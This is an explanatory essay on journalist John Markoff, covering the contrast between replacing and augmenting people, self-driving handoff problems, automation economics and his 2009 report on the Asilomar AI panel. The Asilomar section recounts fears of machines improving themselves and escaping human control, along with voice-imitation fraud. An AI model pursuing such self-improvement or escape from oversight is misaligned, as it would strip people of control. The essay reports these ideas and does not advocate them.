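# John Markoff on artificial intelligence, human augmentation and the risks of AI

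## Who is John Markoff, and where did his interest in human augmentation come from?

John Markoff is an American journalist and historian of computing who covered technology for The New York Times from 1988 to 2016. In 2009 he reported on a meeting at Asilomar, California, where artificial intelligence researchers discussed whether their work might become dangerous. His book *Machines of Loving Grace* (2015) tells the history of computing as a contest between replacing people with machines and using machines to extend people's abilities. The book's central contrast comes from two computing laboratories near Stanford University in the 1960s. Markoff first wrote about them at length in a book on the origins of the personal computer.

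### From antiwar research to the Times

Markoff came to reporting through politics. In the Shorenstein Center's *John Markoff*, an interview for an oral history of journalism and digital technology, he recalled doing "power structure research" for the movement against the Vietnam War, investigative journalism modelled on the work of the sociologist C. Wright Mills. He took a master's degree in sociology in 1976. From 1977 he wrote for Pacific News Service, an alternative news agency in San Francisco, and lived on about $3,000 a year. A Quaker family gave him roughly $6,000 to investigate the military in Silicon Valley. He also wrote about surveillance and how the microprocessor would affect society. By the late 1970s he had concluded that the movement no longer existed. In his farewell piece, *I Covered Tech for the Times for 28 Years*, he wrote that ceasing to be a true believer "was good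 training for being a reporter".

Around 1979, Markoff saw the Alto, an experimental personal computer at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), through a friend who had helped design it. He came away convinced that every desk would have a computer and that a network would connect them all. In 1981 he walked into the office of InfoWorld, a new weekly for the personal computer industry, with his clippings and got a job. He wrote the magazine's pieces on social impact. He became West Coast editor of Byte magazine in 1984, moved to the San Francisco Examiner in 1985 and joined the Times in March 1988.

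Much of his best-known work there was about security and surveillance. In an internal announcement from December 2008, which Ito (2008) posted in *John Markoff*, the paper credited him with the first report of the 1988 worm, a malicious program that was devastating the young internet, and with revealing the Clipper chip, a Clinton administration plan for a government back door into telephones and computers. The announcement moved him from the business section to science, though TechFestNW's *John Markoff* dates his science years from 2010 to 2015.

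AI became Markoff's main subject late in his career. He told Robohub, in *Turning the lens on robotics reporting* (2016), that he had covered computer security until he felt he was writing the same story over and over, while AI and robotics seemed to be making more progress. He had followed driverless vehicles since 2004, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held its first contest for them. In 2013 he shared the Pulitzer Prize for explanatory reporting with Times colleagues. He told the psychologist David Van Nuys in *The Social and Psychological Impact of AI and Robotics*, a 2015 podcast interview, that most of the winning series dealt with Apple's manufacturing in China, but his own article was about AI, robots and the future of factory work. He had wanted to report on robots in China but could not get a visa, so he went to Europe.

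Since leaving the Times, he has worked mostly as a historian. *John Markoff*, a profile from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), lists him as an affiliate of the institute and a former staff historian at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View. He has also held several posts at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS). According to CASBS's *John Markoff*, he is now researching the events around Stanford that led to Silicon Valley in the 1960s, the decade that gave him his main idea.

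The most serious challenge to Markoff's reliability as a reporter came from the journalist Jonathan Littman. In *The Fugitive Game* (1996), Littman charged that Markoff had actively helped in the hunt for the hacker Kevin Mitnick while covering it for the Times, and had concealed this and other conflicts of interest. Markoff wrote a book about the chase with Tsutomu Shimomura, the security expert who helped track Mitnick down. He denied Littman's charge, saying he had flown to the scene independently after talking to his editors and had taken no part in the investigation. The Christian Science Monitor's *Cybercrime Fingers Larger Issue of Privacy* called some of Littman's evidence compelling. Charles Platt, another critic of Markoff's account, wrote in *Mitnick #4* (1996) that Markoff had corrected him on details and held a sincere point of view, though Platt still found it hard to agree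 with.

### Two laboratories near Stanford

John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s and organised the first conference on the subject, at Dartmouth College. He came to Stanford in 1962 and set up the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (SAIL). Markoff usually dates the laboratory to McCarthy's arrival, but according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's memorial of McCarthy, he became its founding director in 1964. Markoff (2024) writes in *Two computer scientists, two visions* that the goal was a machine that would replicate all of a human's physical and mental capabilities, and that McCarthy thought he could design it within a decade.

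Douglas Engelbart worked on the other side of the university, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). His Augmentation Research Center built computer tools that let small groups of information workers write, search and solve problems together. This work produced the mouse and an early form of hypertext, which is text with links between documents. Markoff told Van Nuys that Engelbart's aim was an "intellectual prosthesis". The Pentagon funded both laboratories, which were a couple of miles apart and pursued opposite programmes.

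Markoff took his two main terms from this pair. He uses artificial intelligence (AI) to mean building machines that do by themselves what people do, and so can replace them. Intelligence augmentation (IA) is Engelbart's project of using computers to extend what people can do, alone and in groups. Markoff treats human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, as the successor to IA. He remarked in PBS NewsHour's *NewsHour Bookshelf* that the AI and human-computer interaction communities "basically don't talk to each other".

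The part of Markoff's definition about taking people's place is his own reading of McCarthy. The Los Angeles Times' *John McCarthy dies at 84; the father of artificial intelligence* (2011) gives the purpose of the Dartmouth conference as exploring ways to make a machine that could reason like a human, which leaves open what would happen to the humans. Markoff tends to assume, without argument, that the machine would replace them. In the Van Nuys interview, he treats building a working AI and displacing people as the same thing. The inference may well be fair, since a machine that can do everything a person does can presumably do the person's job, but displacement would be a consequence of McCarthy's stated aim rather than the aim itself.

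McCarthy also did a great deal for human users by pioneering time-sharing, which let many people use one central computer at once. Lester Earnest, a retired Stanford scientist, told the Los Angeles Times that without it the internet "would not have happened nearly as soon as it did". McCarthy's ambition therefore places him on the AI side more clearly than his legacy does.

Engelbart wanted augmentation to help people think better and make better decisions, and he was willing to ask them to learn a difficult instrument to do so. He preferred higher performance to usability and did not set out to build user-friendly machines. Stanford News' *Stanford researcher Doug Engelbart, inventor of the computer mouse, dies* quotes the forecaster Paul Saffo, a friend of Markoff's, on this point.

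Markoff wrote the Times obituaries of both men. McCarthy's appeared in October 2011, and a blog post from that week, *John McCarthy* (Zwicky, 2011), records Markoff's byline. The Christian Science Monitor's *Remembering Douglas C. Engelbart, inventor of the mouse* quotes Markoff's July 2013 obituary of Engelbart on the first mouse. Engelbart gave a sketch to his colleague William English, who made a pine case for the mechanism with a draftsman's help. In his 2024 essay, Markoff wrote that Engelbart's group was trying to extend the human mind and McCarthy's was trying to replace it.

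### The personal computer as an augmentation machine

Markoff's research on the two laboratories went into *What the Dormouse Said: How the Sixties Counterculture Shaped the Personal Computer Industry* (2005). The main title comes from a 1967 Jefferson Airplane song. According to the Computer History Museum's summary of a talk he gave on the book, Markoff argues that military money for basic research, antiwar activism and readily available psychedelic drugs came together on the peninsula south of San Francisco and created the setting in which the personal computer developed. He uses "counterculture" fairly broadly. Black's review of the book describes it as a bohemian openness to new ways of living, combined with a political dislike of the establishment, especially the military-industrial complex.

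The technical side of the story starts with Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research during the Second World War. In a July 1945 article, Bush imagined the Memex, a desk-like device in which a person would store all their books, records and letters and consult them at great speed. He called it "an enlarged intimate supplement" to memory. Engelbart came across the idea while he was a radar technician in the Navy. In 1950 he had a vision of himself sitting at a large screen full of symbols, controlling the information for a whole project with levers, knobs and switches.

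An argument about size and cost made the vision practical. The programmer and entrepreneur Bill Joy retells it in MIT Technology Review's *The Dream of a Lifetime* (2005), a review of Markoff's book. Engelbart read a 1959 conference paper about shrinking a roomful of computing equipment to the size of a suitcase, then a shoe box, then something that fits in the palm of a hand. By February 1960 he had concluded that transistors would keep shrinking and that this would keep increasing computing capacity. Gordon Moore, after whom the industry named this trend, published the same observation five years later. If computers were going to become that cheap, it made sense to start designing for a time when one person could have a whole computer to themselves. With money from J. C. R. Licklider at the Pentagon's research agency and Bob Taylor at NASA, Engelbart's team spent most of the 1960s building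 a prototype, the oN-Line System or NLS.

He showed it in public in December 1968. In ninety minutes he edited text on a screen, followed links between documents and mixed text with graphics and video. Markoff thought the demonstration dazzled the audience because computing had become a tool for communicating and finding information, and because a single person seemed to have all the machine's resources.

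The countercultural half of the book centers on two other men, Myron Stolaroff and Fred Moore. Markoff explained this choice in an online discussion, *John Markoff, WHAT THE DORMOUSE SAID* (Royaltey, 2005). Stolaroff, an engineer at the tape-recorder company Ampex, came to believe that LSD could improve creativity and founded a research group in Menlo Park to study it. Almost four hundred people took the drug there, many of them technical, including Engelbart. Moore, a pacifist and draft resister, co-founded the Homebrew Computer Club, a hobbyists' group that Markoff credits with leading directly to the personal computer industry. The novelist Ken Kesey also connects the counterculture with computing. In a scene from *What the Dormouse Said*, he watches an hour-long demonstration of NLS, sighs and says, "It's the next thing after acid."

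McCarthy was also involved with Homebrew, and his approach to the club shows some of the difference between the laboratories. When it formed in 1975, he offered to host its third meeting at SAIL. He also advertised in its newsletter for people to join a club that would share time on a large computer, although the hobbyists wanted machines of their own. Markoff commented to the participants in Royaltey's discussion that people have difficulty "stepping out of their paradigms".

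James Grimmelmann was enjoying Markoff's book when he wrote about it, but he did not believe its main thesis. In Laboratorium's *What the Dormouse Said* (2006), a blog post, he objected that Markoff treats two inventions as one: a better way of dealing with a computer, and having a computer all to yourself. He argued that the second owed a lot to the minicomputers that companies had been making smaller and cheaper for years. The objection seems right about Engelbart, since even in Markoff's wording, the machine of 1968 only appeared to serve one person. Joy objected that virtual memory, which lets a computer run programs larger than its physical memory, and the ability to run several programs at once came largely from universities and laboratories outside California. His example is a time-sharing system at the University of Michigan that was serving 30 to 40 people simultaneously by 1967.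 He also thought that SAIL and similar systems mattered as much to personal computing as Engelbart did.

Michael Swaine, who had worked with Markoff at InfoWorld, was friendlier. Writing in Dr. Dobb's in 2005, he accepted that the politics of people like Moore had influenced the direction of personal computing, but pointed out that several writers, including himself, had already told that story. He did not accept that LSD had made Engelbart more creative. He thought the original part of the book was its documentation of the two laboratories, rather than the story promised in the subtitle. That judgement is still sound, because the claim that a culture caused a machine is hard to test and Markoff's critics easily found other plausible causes, while Markoff's account of what Engelbart wanted and built does not depend on that claim.

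### How one book led to the next

Markoff has said much the same as Swaine about where the value lay. He told Van Nuys that *Machines of Loving Grace* began with an observation left over from *Dormouse*, that the two laboratories had stood for two philosophies and that a separate research community had descended from each. He first planned the new book as the stories of two people, one who embodied AI and one who embodied IA, but well into the project one of them refused to cooperate. He kept the two ideas and replaced the pair with a large cast of designers, and he was especially interested in those who had crossed from AI to IA. He conceded that criticism of the number of names was probably fair.

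Markoff came to the material already sympathetic to Engelbart. In 2005 he called him "the Moses of modern computing", and he told Van Nuys that he kept meeting researchers who had gone into AI because they saw *2001: A Space Odyssey* and wanted to build HAL, the film's talking computer, "which was not my reaction". He had begun by investigating the military in Silicon Valley and then covered the social effects of the microprocessor, so he was likely to warm to an engineer who put people at the centre of the design. Yet he started the book from a difficulty he wanted to work out in Engelbart's approach, rather than from a conviction that Engelbart had the answer. A tool that makes one worker much more capable may also mean that an employer needs fewer workers.

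## What is Markoff's choice between replacing people and augmenting them, and does it hold up?

*Machines of Loving Grace* addresses this difficulty. Perkowitz (2016), in *Removing Humans from the AI Loop*, quotes Markoff as calling it a "paradox" that technologies which extend people's intellectual power "can displace them as well".

In *The Transhuman Condition*, a Harper's excerpt from the book, Markoff (2015) argues roughly as follows. The two communities that grew out of the Stanford laboratories differ in ethics as well as technique, because AI researchers, unlike Engelbart's successors, have mostly not worried about whether their systems leave a role for individual humans. That mattered less while AI kept disappointing the people who worked on it. But sensors, processors and storage became cheap, researchers moved from symbolic logic towards statistics and machine learning, and engineers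 could finally build machines that see, listen, speak and move around. It then became "rational" (the quotation marks are Markoff's) to design people out of a system when it would cost less or perform better without them. Designers must therefore decide, as an ethical matter, whether to design humans into or out of transport, farming, manufacturing and entertainment.

The last step comes partly from the computer scientist Alan Kay. In Whitman College's *Rise of the Robots*, a 2015 interview, Markoff recalled talking with Kay about whether machines would be our slaves, our masters or our partners. Kay saw this as a design question. That is easy to accept, since someone designs every machine, but Markoff needs the stronger claim that designers could realistically have built something else and that doing so would have made a difference to the people affected. His cases give better evidence that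 designers had alternatives than that those alternatives would have made a difference.

### Engineers who changed sides

Markoff's earliest case is Bill Duvall, who joined the team at SRI building Shakey, a six-foot stack of gear, sensors and motorised wheels. Its makers meant it to be the first truly autonomous mobile robot. Shakey would stand motionless for minutes before it moved, and it often broke down or drained its batteries. Down the hall, Engelbart's group was building NLS, which Marvin Minsky, a prominent AI researcher at MIT, dismissed as a glorified word processor. Duvall found NLS more interesting than the robot and changed groups. On 29 October 1969 he linked NLS to a computer in Los Angeles, the first connection over the network that became the internet.

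Terry Winograd made a similar move later. As a graduate student at MIT in the 1960s, he studied human language to build software that could hold a conversation. In the 1980s he attended seminars at Berkeley with the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, who persuaded him that intelligent machines had limits, and he left AI partly for that reason. A decade later he was advising Larry Page, a Stanford student who later co-founded Google, and told him to work on web search rather than something more far-fetched.

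Markoff suggests that PageRank, Page's original method for ordering search results, may be the most powerful example of human augmentation in history. It pooled the judgements people had already made about which information was valuable. Markoff also reports the complaint that Google was siphoning off the intellectual labour of vast numbers of people who did not know they were contributing. Even this example involves groups with different interests. Searchers gained an extended mind, the people whose judgements made it possible got a searchable web in return, and Google kept the right to make money from the results.

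Duvall and Winograd show that a good engineer could move from one community to the other, but they are weaker evidence that engineers made the choice on ethical grounds. As Markoff tells it, Duvall left because Shakey was a disappointment, and Winograd left partly because he came to doubt that intelligent machines could do what their builders hoped. Neither seems to have given up a working machine because it would put people out of a job. AI's failures were much of the reason to switch to augmentation in those years, and an engineer whose AI system works well doesn't have that reason.

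Siri, Apple's voice assistant, also complicates the distinction, because its techniques came from AI and its purpose from augmentation. Markoff calls it a distant descendant of Shakey, because the robot's team took up speech control towards the end of the project, and the name is a nod to SRI. Yet two of its designers, Adam Cheyer and Tom Gruber, regard Engelbart as their hero, as Markoff told Robohub. They wanted to build something like the Knowledge Navigator, an intelligent assistant that Apple had imagined in a 1987 video, according to Lever Talent's *Perspectives of an AI Legend*, a later interview with Markoff. Perkowitz accordingly counts Siri as augmentation. This mixed origin supports Markoff's view that the technology leaves designers some choice. It also means that nobody can tell whether a product is AI or IA from which laboratory its parts came from.

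Markoff told Robohub that about half of the AI field felt strongly that AI technologies should keep humans in the loop, so he did not think the two communities were completely divided by temperament either.

### The self-driving car as a test case

Markoff calls Google's driverless car "a pure AI" because it replaces human agency and intelligence with a machine. In October 2010 he revealed in the Times that Google had been testing such cars on public roads in California, with a person behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong. According to a slide for his talk *Second Thoughts on Autonomy*, self-driving cars were a reality during that period "but nobody noticed".

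Engineers use the term "handoff problem" for the difficulty of returning control to an inattentive person when an automated system cannot handle a situation. A car that drives itself well most of the time gives its driver little reason to watch the road. When Google let employees use its cars for commuting, some stopped paying attention, and at least one fell asleep. At 60 miles an hour, a driver who needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and take over will have travelled 440 feet. Better automation does not obviously help, because emergencies become rarer and the driver is even less ready for them.

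In 2014 Google showed a small prototype car with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal. Its top speed was about 25 miles an hour. Google had dealt with the handoff problem by eliminating the human driver who was supposed to take over from the car.

This is awkward for anyone who takes "design humans in" as the humane rule. There is a formal argument that adding a person should never hurt. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) models a human who decides, for each category of situation, whether to act or to delegate to a machine. Write ℓ for the loss, meaning how badly the decisions turn out. Then

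ℓ(human with machine) ≤ ℓ(human alone) and ℓ(human with machine) ≤ ℓ(machine alone).

The human could always delegate or never delegate, so by picking the better of the two in each category, they can do at least as well as either one alone. But this guarantee holds only if the human delegates optimally, which a drowsy commuter with a few seconds to act does not. Supervision can therefore make a car less safe if the supervisor takes over when they should not, or if engineers release a weaker machine because they are counting on someone to step in.

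Gradual improvement may not make imperfect automation perfect. The economist David Autor and the technologist James Manyika argue in *A Better Way to Think About AI* (The Atlantic, 2025) that imperfect automation is no more a first step towards perfect automation than jumping halfway across a canyon is a first step towards crossing it.

Markoff does have an answer, though it requires a more careful definition of "in the loop." He told Robohub about Toyota's plan for a car with a kind of guardian angel that watches over the driver. The person drives the whole time, and so stays attentive, while the machine monitors for mistakes. Nobody has to suddenly start paying attention and take control. The handoff problem is a strong objection to having a person supervise a machine, but hardly one to having a machine protect a person, which is much closer to what Engelbart had in mind.

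Perkowitz, a physicist who liked the book, took the same side. He describes Markoff's ride in a self-driving car at 60 miles an hour and how nerve-racking it was to "trust the car". He also repeats the example of a four-way stop, where human drivers glance at one another to settle who goes first and driverless cars would need another way to coordinate. He suggests it might be better to keep people in the driver's seat, with smart sensors and software to help them. Neither example settles much, because Perkowitz himself expects people to get over the fear, and coordination at a junction looks like a problem engineers can solve. The handoff problem is harder because it comes from how people behave when they have nothing to do.

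Whether removing the steering wheel augments or replaces people also depends on which person is meant. A car without controls extends what a blind passenger can do on their own, but it replaces a taxi driver.

### One person's tool, another person's job

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb make this objection to Markoff by name in Brookings' *The Turing Transformation* (2023). They argue that automating one person's work can augment another's, and that whose skills a machine replaces matters much more than whether it replaces any.

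In their model of how this could work, a job has two tasks, and a firm's output is limited by whichever task gets less done, so Y = min(y₁, y₂). The first task needs a rare skill and the second does not. Splitting the job between people wastes a share β of the output, so before AI, firms hire only skilled workers, who do both tasks. If a machine performs the first task at a cost of c per unit, any worker can spend both working hours on the second, and each yields 2(1 − β)(1 − c) after the firm pays for the machine. If there are α workers for every skilled one, the sector yields 2α(1 − β)(1 − c), compared with 1 before. Firms adopt the machine when this figure exceeds 1, which is more likely when the old arrangement shut out many unskilled workers. The skilled workers then lose their premium, while total wages rise. If everyone already has the skill, so that α = 1, adopting the machine can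 lower wages.

The total wage gain depends on firms competing for workers, so that workers capture the new surplus. The three economists concede that the owners of AI may have enough market power to take that surplus instead.

London taxi drivers are their clearest example. They used to study for three or four years to memorise the city's streets, and then digital maps gave the same ability to anyone with a phone. Taxi drivers' wages fell, but many more people could now do the work. In the United States there were about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone. These figures don't measure hours or pay.

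The converse case, in which tools meant to augment people displace them, is worse for Markoff. His best examples of augmentation are personal computers and the internet, which both descend from Engelbart's work. The Brookings economists point to evidence that computers helped highly educated workers most and displaced people who did routine bookkeeping, clerical and manufacturing work. On this account, the augmentation tradition contributed to inequality and a shrinking middle class.

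The economists disagree with Markoff partly because they read his terms too strictly. They take augmentation to mean machines that do things people cannot do, so they classify software that suggests answers to call-centre workers as automation. But the workers in their example talk to the customers and can ignore the suggestions, and the least experienced improve the most. Engelbart would surely have called that augmentation. The economists' larger point still holds, because a firm could give its workers excellent tools, leave them in charge, and still employ fewer people.

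Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, arguing that we can distinguish taking over a task from making a worker better at it only if we hold the rest of the economy fixed. If automation makes a product cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that the industry needs additional workers. He is criticizing economists who want to build "pro-worker AI", but his argument applies equally to the hope that choosing IA over AI will protect employment.

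Markoff accepts a good deal of this. After the book came out, he told Robohub that the effect of automation on work was much murkier than either the press or scientists seemed to think. The Kirkus review of *Machines of Loving Grace*, the most critical of the reviews, fairly complained that he acknowledged the likelihood of profound job losses without fully exploring it. The contrast between AI and IA is useful for describing what a person gets to do when working with a machine, but it does not predict how many people will have the work or what it will pay.

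### Engineers, employers and profit

Even if a designer knows exactly which system would be better for people, the designer's employer still has to want it. Markoff concedes this in the book, writing that companies decide largely on profitability and efficiency, and that it would be remarkable for a Silicon Valley company to reject a profitable technology for ethical reasons. He had discussed the same difficulty with Winograd in 2006.

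Markoff later gave a more concrete example of this concession, about call centres, in the Lever Talent interview. A company can employ fewer, more skilled operators and support them with technology, or it can replace them all with an automated system. Even the first option, which augments people, leaves fewer operators employed. Markoff said that profit margins, rather than the engineers' intentions, may decide which option a company chooses, and that the fate of these jobs would be a telling sign of what automation does to workers.

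Markoff believes designers share responsibility for how their machines affect people. He objects to the attitude he often met in Silicon Valley, "that we're just cogs in a wheel", and told Whitman College that it was no longer acceptable as a design philosophy. He quotes a builder of next-generation robots who said of the effect on people, "You can't think about that". He described a better model in the roboticist Ron Arkin's talk "How to NOT Build a Terminator", which urged 200 specialists in humanoid robots to treat such consequences as part of design. He also took hope from young engineers around Stanford and Berkeley who were thinking about these issues.

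These replies concern how engineers ought to think, but the objection was about how much power they have. Toyota's experience provides a better reply. The company had been moving towards fully automated assembly lines but began putting people back because, as Markoff explained to Robohub, an automated line may be very reliable but it is frozen. Skilled workers notice ways to improve the process. Keeping people was the more profitable choice here, and a designer who knows of such a case can make an argument that a manager will listen to. That argument works only as long as the workers know something useful that the machine cannot learn, so it is not a general defence of human labour.

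Markoff may put too much of the choice on designers. In a favourable review, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Novash (2015) took the lesson to be that society as a whole, not only developers, should think about these consequences. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, one of Markoff's heroes in the book, acted on that view around 1950, when he wrote to warn labour leaders that software-controlled machines might destroy many of their members' jobs. In the Lever Talent interview, Markoff named shareholders, chief executives and consumers alongside engineers as the people who decide. That list is more realistic than the book's emphasis on design, though it makes it harder to say who should do what.

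### What would a designer actually do?

Markoff's excerpt ends by calling for "a new moral calculus" but does not provide one. His sympathies are plain enough, although Metro Silicon Valley's *Man and Machine*, a friendly preview of the book, observed that he "doesn't take sides" and wants the two camps to work together. Perkowitz reports that Markoff found the prospect of robots looking after the elderly "disturbing" and wanted to use technology to help human carers instead. But within months of the book's publication, Markoff was saying that he had changed his view, as ageing populations came to seem more important to him. A designer cannot learn from the contrast between AI and IA how to weigh a lonely person's need for some care against their need for a human to provide it.

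The book's form probably contributes to this. Kirkus found it too biographical, and although a history of individual innovators is a good way to show that people made different choices, it gives little help in working out which choice to make next.

Recent technical work comes closer to giving designers practical guidance. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), Gabriel Unger, an economist at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argue that AI can develop in several directions and that too much research goes into replacing human labour. They do not oppose all automation, but they want a research programme for AI that collaborates with people. They say this poses engineering problems that automation research tends to ignore.

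One of Unger and Narayanan's proposals is the "white box" agent, an AI system that shows its sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as it works, so that a person can step in partway. They ask readers to imagine a world without open-source software, in which coding agents learned to produce finished programs instead of readable source code. Programmers would have nothing to inspect or change, and the agents would replace them rather than amplify their abilities. Unger and Narayanan think most other professions are in roughly this position now, because fields such as law and medicine have no public records of intermediate steps comparable to those programmers keep of their code. They also want agents to be fast enough for real conversation, because people would delegate to an agent that took 20 minutes to answer each question rather than work alongside it.

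This is much more specific than asking engineers to have good values, but it is also subject to Markoff's paradox. Companies are already gathering records of how people do their jobs, often, as Unger and Narayanan point out, to automate those jobs. The same records could train an agent that explains itself to a lawyer or one that replaces the lawyer.

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg is concerned that a brilliant AI collaborator can make decisions people do not understand, or leave them with tasks they cannot finish (KQED, *The Problem with Having a Superhuman Teammate (with Jon Kleinberg)*, 2026). He and his colleagues had studied this problem in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Kleinberg and Anderson, 2024), using versions of chess in which a strong program has to cooperate with a much weaker one. Conventional engines, which look for near-optimal moves, made inadequate partners because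 they were not designed to allow for a teammate who might not see the point of a move. The researchers then built programs to be compatible with weaker partners. These did better in the team games than a leading type of engine based on AlphaZero, even though they were worse at ordinary chess.

The weaker partners were chess engines, not people, so the experiment is only loosely comparable to people using machines in an office or a car. Still, it gives Markoff's distinction between replacing and augmenting people a technical basis that his own cases lack. If the best solo player were automatically the best partner, engineers could focus on capability and let users decide later whether to be augmented or replaced. In these games, being a good partner was a separate property that engineers had to build in, so they could not leave that choice until later.

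Whether people and AI do better together is also an empirical question, and the evidence supports augmentation less than Engelbart's admirers might expect. Earlier research found that teams of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*. The institute's researchers reanalysed the evidence and concluded that this verdict was too pessimistic because it neglected human learning. Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, describes work at MIT on predicting when an AI assistant will improve or reduce a team's accuracy, and how to intervene.

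## What did Markoff report about loss of control, weapons and surveillance?

Markoff's choice between replacing people and augmenting them assumes that people will still be able to choose. In July 2009 he reported that a group of leading AI researchers had met in private to discuss, among other things, whether people would keep that ability. His article, *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), ran on the front page of the Sunday Times. Its headline was misleading about what the researchers thought.

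### The 2009 meeting at Asilomar

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, set up the panel in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Almost all of its 25 members were AI researchers. After several months of emails and phone calls, most of them met at the Asilomar conference grounds on Monterey Bay. Those present included Sebastian Thrun, who led Google's driverless car project, and the philosopher Margaret Boden. Markoff dated the meeting 25 February 2009, but AAAI gives 21–22 February, a weekend, and the organisers are more likely to be right.

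AAAI had asked the panel to respond to concerns that people might lose control of intelligent machines. Much of this worry goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that smart machines would design ever smarter ones, which he called an "intelligence explosion". The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge later popularised the Singularity, a predicted moment when smarter-than-human machines cause change too fast for people to foresee.

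According to The New York Times article, the researchers generally discounted the possibility of "highly centralized superintelligences", meaning machines far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, and the idea that intelligence might arise spontaneously from the internet. They were more worried that AI might destroy a widening range of jobs and that people would have to get used to machines that increasingly copy human behaviour. They also agreed that robots able to kill autonomously either existed already or soon would. They paid particular attention to crime, asking what a criminal could do with software that imitates a human voice or mines the personal information on smartphones. Some computer worms and viruses had proved so hard to eradicate that the researchers spoke of a "cockroach" stage of machine intelligence.

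Horvitz told Markoff he had thought AAAI would eventually have to make some kind of statement, because people worried about intelligent machines were becoming more vocal. He was not a believer himself, and said that technologists were replacing religion and that their ideas resembled the Rapture, the Christian belief that the faithful will be carried up to heaven.

Tom Mitchell, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, said the meeting had changed his thinking. He had arrived optimistic, believing that both Bill Joy, who feared ultrasmart machines, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who looked forward to them, were far off in their predictions. He left wanting to be more outspoken, particularly about the vast amounts of data that computers collect on people's lives.

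Markoff also spoke to Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 Asilomar meeting where biologists discussed the hazards of moving genes between organisms. Berg advised scientists to talk to the public early, before the two sides became entrenched as they had over genetically modified food. He offered no view on how dangerous AI was.

### The article and the panel's own report

A month later the chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), published their own account, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group that studied these questions suggested a campaign to tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were.

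The headline on Markoff's article therefore gave nearly the opposite impression. So did the caption "Servant now, master later?" under a photograph of a robot that could recharge itself. Newspaper editors usually write headlines and captions, and Markoff reported that the researchers discounted superintelligence. But he also explained Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's Singularity without mentioning that the panel doubted both, so a reader could easily assume that these were what worried the scientists.

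Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009), a blog post by a computer scientist who knew several of the panelists, complained that the article "read a bit like a bad science fiction story". But the post also shows that the panel was less united than the chairs' summary suggests. The blogger had talked to David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on pace and control. McAllester expected an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer repeatedly improves itself. He said the Singularity could come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually. Markoff did not quote him. Quoting him would have made the article more alarming, but it would also have shown readers more of the range of opinion on the panel.

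The article opens with scientists debating "whether there should be limits on research" that might lead to a loss of human control. It later mentions that some research might take place in a high-security laboratory. In their interim report a month later, the panel's chairs proposed no limits and asked for more research. Markoff had some basis for his wording, because AAAI had told the panel to consider guidelines for research and policies that might constrain autonomous systems. He seems to have reported a question on the panel's agenda that the chairs did not take up in their report.

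The main omission from Markoff's 2009 Times article is the chairs' request for research on verification. Despite their scepticism, the panelists shared a sense that better methods for "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems" would be valuable. Some also wanted a clearer definition of an intelligence explosion and technical work on how likely its different forms were. Someone can think a disaster improbable and still want to check what a system will do before relying on it. Much of today's AI safety research would fit the panel's description.

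The two texts also differ over the biologists' 1975 meeting at Asilomar. Markoff wrote that AAAI had "purposefully evoked" that meeting and that its own could be pivotal for the field. The chairs liked the symbolism of scientists taking responsibility, and they hoped to write something as crisp and readable as the 1975 report. But they said they had chosen Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", and that "the symbolism stops there". They wrote that the biologists had met during a moratorium on some of their research and urgently needed to deal with a new power to alter genes, while AI had made "relatively graceful" progress, which its own researchers found somewhat disappointing. The passage reads like a correction to Markoff's article, though it doesn't mention the article.

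Markoff's article covers jobs and weapons more fully than the interim report, which does not discuss job losses and mentions the targeting of weapons only as an example of a high-stakes decision. The two agree on crime, though the chairs added that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet used AI in this way. They also asked for research on "fluid transitions between automated reasoning and human control", the handoff problem that Google later encountered with its cars.

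Markoff told readers to expect a report later in 2009. The panel's chairs called their report interim, and no final version seems to have followed. The text was still titled *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* when Horvitz and Selman (2012) reprinted it in a book about the Singularity, and AAAI's page on the panel has only the chairs' report.

Markoff returned to one of the Asilomar fears in 2016. In an article that the blog Afflictor excerpts, he asked readers to imagine a call in which a computer imitates their ageing mother's voice and says she has forgotten her banking password. He called this science fiction, "but just barely", and criminals now make such calls.

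### Surveillance

Mitchell's concern about personal data was familiar to Markoff, who had been writing about surveillance since the 1970s. His article of 9 November 2002, *Pentagon Plans a Computer System That Would Peek at Personal Data* (Markoff, 2002), described a DARPA project called Total Information Awareness. Its director was John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser. He wanted analysts to be able to search, without a search warrant, emails, calling records, bank and credit card transactions and travel documents for signs of terrorism. The Pentagon would have needed new legislation to deploy the system.

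Poindexter had already described the plan in speeches and public documents, and Markoff explained to a large audience what the documents meant. The Times columnist William Safire, in *You Are a Suspect*, credited Markoff and then Robert O'Harrow of The Washington Post with revealing the extent of the operation.

In a second article, *Many Tools of Big Brother Are Up and Running*, Markoff and Schwartz (2002) reported that most of the system's parts already existed, because people had willingly adopted email, online shopping, mobile phones and electronic road tolls. A common data format called XML allowed different computers to read one another's records, so the government could link thousands of databases without merging them.

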